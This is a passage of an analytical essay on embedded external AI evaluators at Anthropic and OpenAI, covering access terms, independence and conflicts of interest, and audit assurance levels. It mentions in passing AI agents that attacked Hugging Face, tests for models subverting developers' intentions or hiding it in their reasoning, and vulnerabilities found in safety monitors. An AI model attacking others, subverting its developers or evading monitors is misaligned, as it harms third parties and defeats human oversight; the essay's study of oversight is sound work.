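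METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and much wider access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the consultancy Accenture is an evaluator and that Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

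OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their main terms. Apollo will look for evidence on four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. METR can set its own priorities when it studies OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within agreed limits on access and resources.

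METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI are the closest comparison, since each has a team of six:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Internal systems | Roughly those open to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Free only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
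| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two agreed reports |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Reply to redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI can't demand that Apollo redact a finding just because it's unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

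This rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours, since one employee's impression may be wrong. But it would also weaken an inquiry into why people made a decision. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager discouraged her from stopping a test. If the manager did so only in conversation, no record will confirm it, and OpenAI may honestly be unable to confirm it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The Columbia investigators, by contrast, could publish workers' accounts of schedule pressure even though senior managers denied it.

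Critics found OpenAI's terms too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about a manager will therefore probably stay silent.

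OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Her statement is compatible with the criticism, because an evaluator can learn a great deal about one training run without learning much about how the company makes decisions.

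### The minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce, had published a standard for judging such schemes before either company announced its terms. More than 100 people signed its open letter of 18 September, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

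1. Evaluators are independent. The company does not own them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different kinds of expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to limited redactions, and can speak to the board without a filter.
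4. The company cannot retaliate against them, and their funding would survive an unflattering report.
5. They have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic nearly meets the fifth condition. The letter allows exceptions only for data belonging to customers and other third parties, but Anthropic withholds its models' architecture. That could matter if an architectural detail made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. On the third condition, Anthropic gives METR better terms than it gives SecureBio, which cannot publish without permission.

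OpenAI does better on the second condition, because its four organisations bring different skills. Anthropic has only one evaluator, METR, in its top tier. If METR misses a danger, there is no other evaluator with similar access to catch it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each chosen at least one evaluator whose independence is questionable under the first condition. Anthropic announced a business partnership with Accenture in December 2025, before it made Accenture an evaluator. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but having discussed a sale makes it closer to OpenAI than an ordinary outsider would be.

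OpenAI's scheme falls well short of Altman's pledge, because it denies evaluators Slack and lets them talk only to approved colleagues, restrictions that no employee doing comparable work would face. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but reaches the same conclusion. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. The accord requires only independent assessment, so the agreements may fulfill it and still fall short of the pledge. OpenAI calls this the first phase. A reasonable test of its intentions will be whether the approved lists get longer in the next one.

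### Money, friends and future jobs

The harshest criticism of METR came before the terms were known. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

On independence, Gyges draws partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and that METR's staff would probably fail a similar test. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff have worked at the main AI companies, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

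These ties come partly from a shortage of specialists. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of those who do learned at the companies that build them. A strict ban on former employees would make evaluation teams more independent but less skilled. A narrower rule could still remove the worst conflicts, for example by barring people from reviewing a company that has employed them in the past two years or that employs a close friend or partner. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't make evaluators less reluctant to criticise a friend.

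METR is more financially independent of the companies it evaluates than the auditors in Gujarat were of the factories that hired and paid them. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them free for tests and research. Infobae reports that it refuses donations from the companies it evaluates and from their employees. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating for some time if it lost any one company's goodwill.

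Some critics have also examined where the donors' money comes from. In September Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz supports METR through organisations whose funds depend partly on shares in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the allegation without verifying it. Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the company's valuation in May. Moskovitz replied that his foundation owns all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, said it had not received the shares.

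These replies address personal gain, but a foundation also has more to give away if its shares rise, so a conflict of interest is still possible. This does not show that any donor has influenced METR's work. METR could reduce suspicion by publishing which of its large donors hold shares in the companies it evaluates.

If Joe Bak-Coleman's criticism is right, that would go beyond the Forum's own detailed standard for independence, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he points out that the Forum's members are also tied to one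 another. For instance, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce.

The last point matters for the second condition because organisations that share advisers and worry about the same dangers may also overlook the same ones. Two such evaluators may be good at detecting a model that deceives its developers but have little to say about one that harms a lonely teenager. The signatories of the Forum's letter include people with quite different concerns, such as Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. The letter asks for differing viewpoints, but the company still chooses whom to invite.

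METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it simply protects Anthropic. In May, METR said that Anthropic's report did not support its own conclusion. But METR also agreed that the risk was low, and its next review of a risk report did too, according to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The November finding is harder to interpret. It embarrassed Anthropic because the company had called for a slower pace, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may like to hear that its AI is improving twice as fast as before. A finding that could only harm the company, such as a broken commitment or a safeguard that does not work, would be better evidence of independence. The vulnerabilities METR found in Anthropic's monitors are closer to that kind of finding.

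### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to argue, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and would treat its findings as the results of a pilot.

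Sampling gives a rough idea of how much six people might miss. Suppose they can read 10% of a company's incident records, chosen at random. If a problem appears in 30 records, they will almost certainly see it, because the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If a problem appears in only three records, a small team's chance of detecting it falls to 27%. OpenAI had about three clear warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. So a small team can detect bad habits but may well miss the few records that precede a disaster.

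Instead of reading at random, evaluators can start with the most severe alerts, use AI to search the rest, and ask employees where to look. A tip from one worried engineer could help more than doubling the team. The rules on conversations with employees therefore matter a great deal, and Anthropic's terms are likely to produce better findings than OpenAI's from the same number of evaluators.

The difference in authority is more serious. A bank can't send its examiners home, and it must give them the documents they ask for. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic allows it to, and better publication rights have not changed that. The prospect of bad publicity gives METR some protection, but a company under enough commercial pressure might end the arrangement anyway. It could also keep METR and gradually narrow what METR's staff can see, which the public might not notice unless METR complained.

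METR can only report what it finds, and even overseers with legal authority don't always get problems fixed in time. The Federal Reserve's review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 concluded that Fed supervisors had identified problems at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, was much more positive than Krell. He told Global Security Mag that the pilot was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for, and that models going rogue are a business risk for the companies themselves. Both could be right, since a voluntary pilot with six people can improve on earlier reviews and still be much weaker than bank supervision.

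Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Employee-like access at several developers would make METR a more attractive target, so some of the companies' caution is justified.

### What an audit could assure

The word "audit" can suggest more certainty than a review provides. METR has said that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots, not audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues use the word for a stricter process in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

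Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest is continuous verification that would still work if the company were trying to deceive its auditors. Higher levels require auditors to take less on trust. Auditors at the lowest level might accept the company's list of incidents and check how it handled them, while those at the highest would need their own way of finding incidents missing from that list.

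Apollo's four months at OpenAI belong near the bottom of this scale, however skilled the team is, because OpenAI selects much of the material. METR's arrangement at Anthropic ranks higher because it is meant to continue and METR's staff can look around for themselves. But METR still relies on Anthropic's systems and records. A company could probably hide a training run on computers that METR doesn't know about. To reach the highest level, auditors might need evidence that the company does not control, such as electricity use or data from the firms that supply its computers.

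Few people accuse either company of hiding training runs, and a lower level is enough to catch honest mistakes like the miscounted survey answer. The higher levels matter more if companies agree to slow down together, as Amodei wants. Each company would then gain by secretly continuing while its rivals kept their promises, so none could safely rely on an audit that assumed the others were honest.
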